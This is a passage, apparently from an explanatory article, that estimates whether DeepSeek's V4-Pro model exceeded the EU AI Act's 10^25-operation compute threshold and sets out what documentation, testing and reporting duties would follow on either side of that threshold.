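The remaining 3% is about 3 × 10²³ operations, or about 250,000 GPU-hours at the chip speed implied by V3's figures. Training R1 from V3-Base took 147,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek's later training for V4 was more elaborate, because it trained separate specialists and then combined them into one model. GPU-hours are only a rough guide, since chips do less arithmetic per hour when a model is writing answers. Still, V4-Pro could quite easily have crossed the threshold.

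An exact total wouldn't settle the model's legal status either. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities, size or number of business users in the EU.

If the model falls below the threshold, DeepSeek's open licence probably exempts it from preparing the technical documentation, including the compute figure. If the model is above the threshold, DeepSeek would have to prepare that documentation, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. So DeepSeek may not routinely have to record the compute figure, even though that figure would help show whether the exemption applies. The Commission can still ask for the figure, but it doesn't have to publish it.
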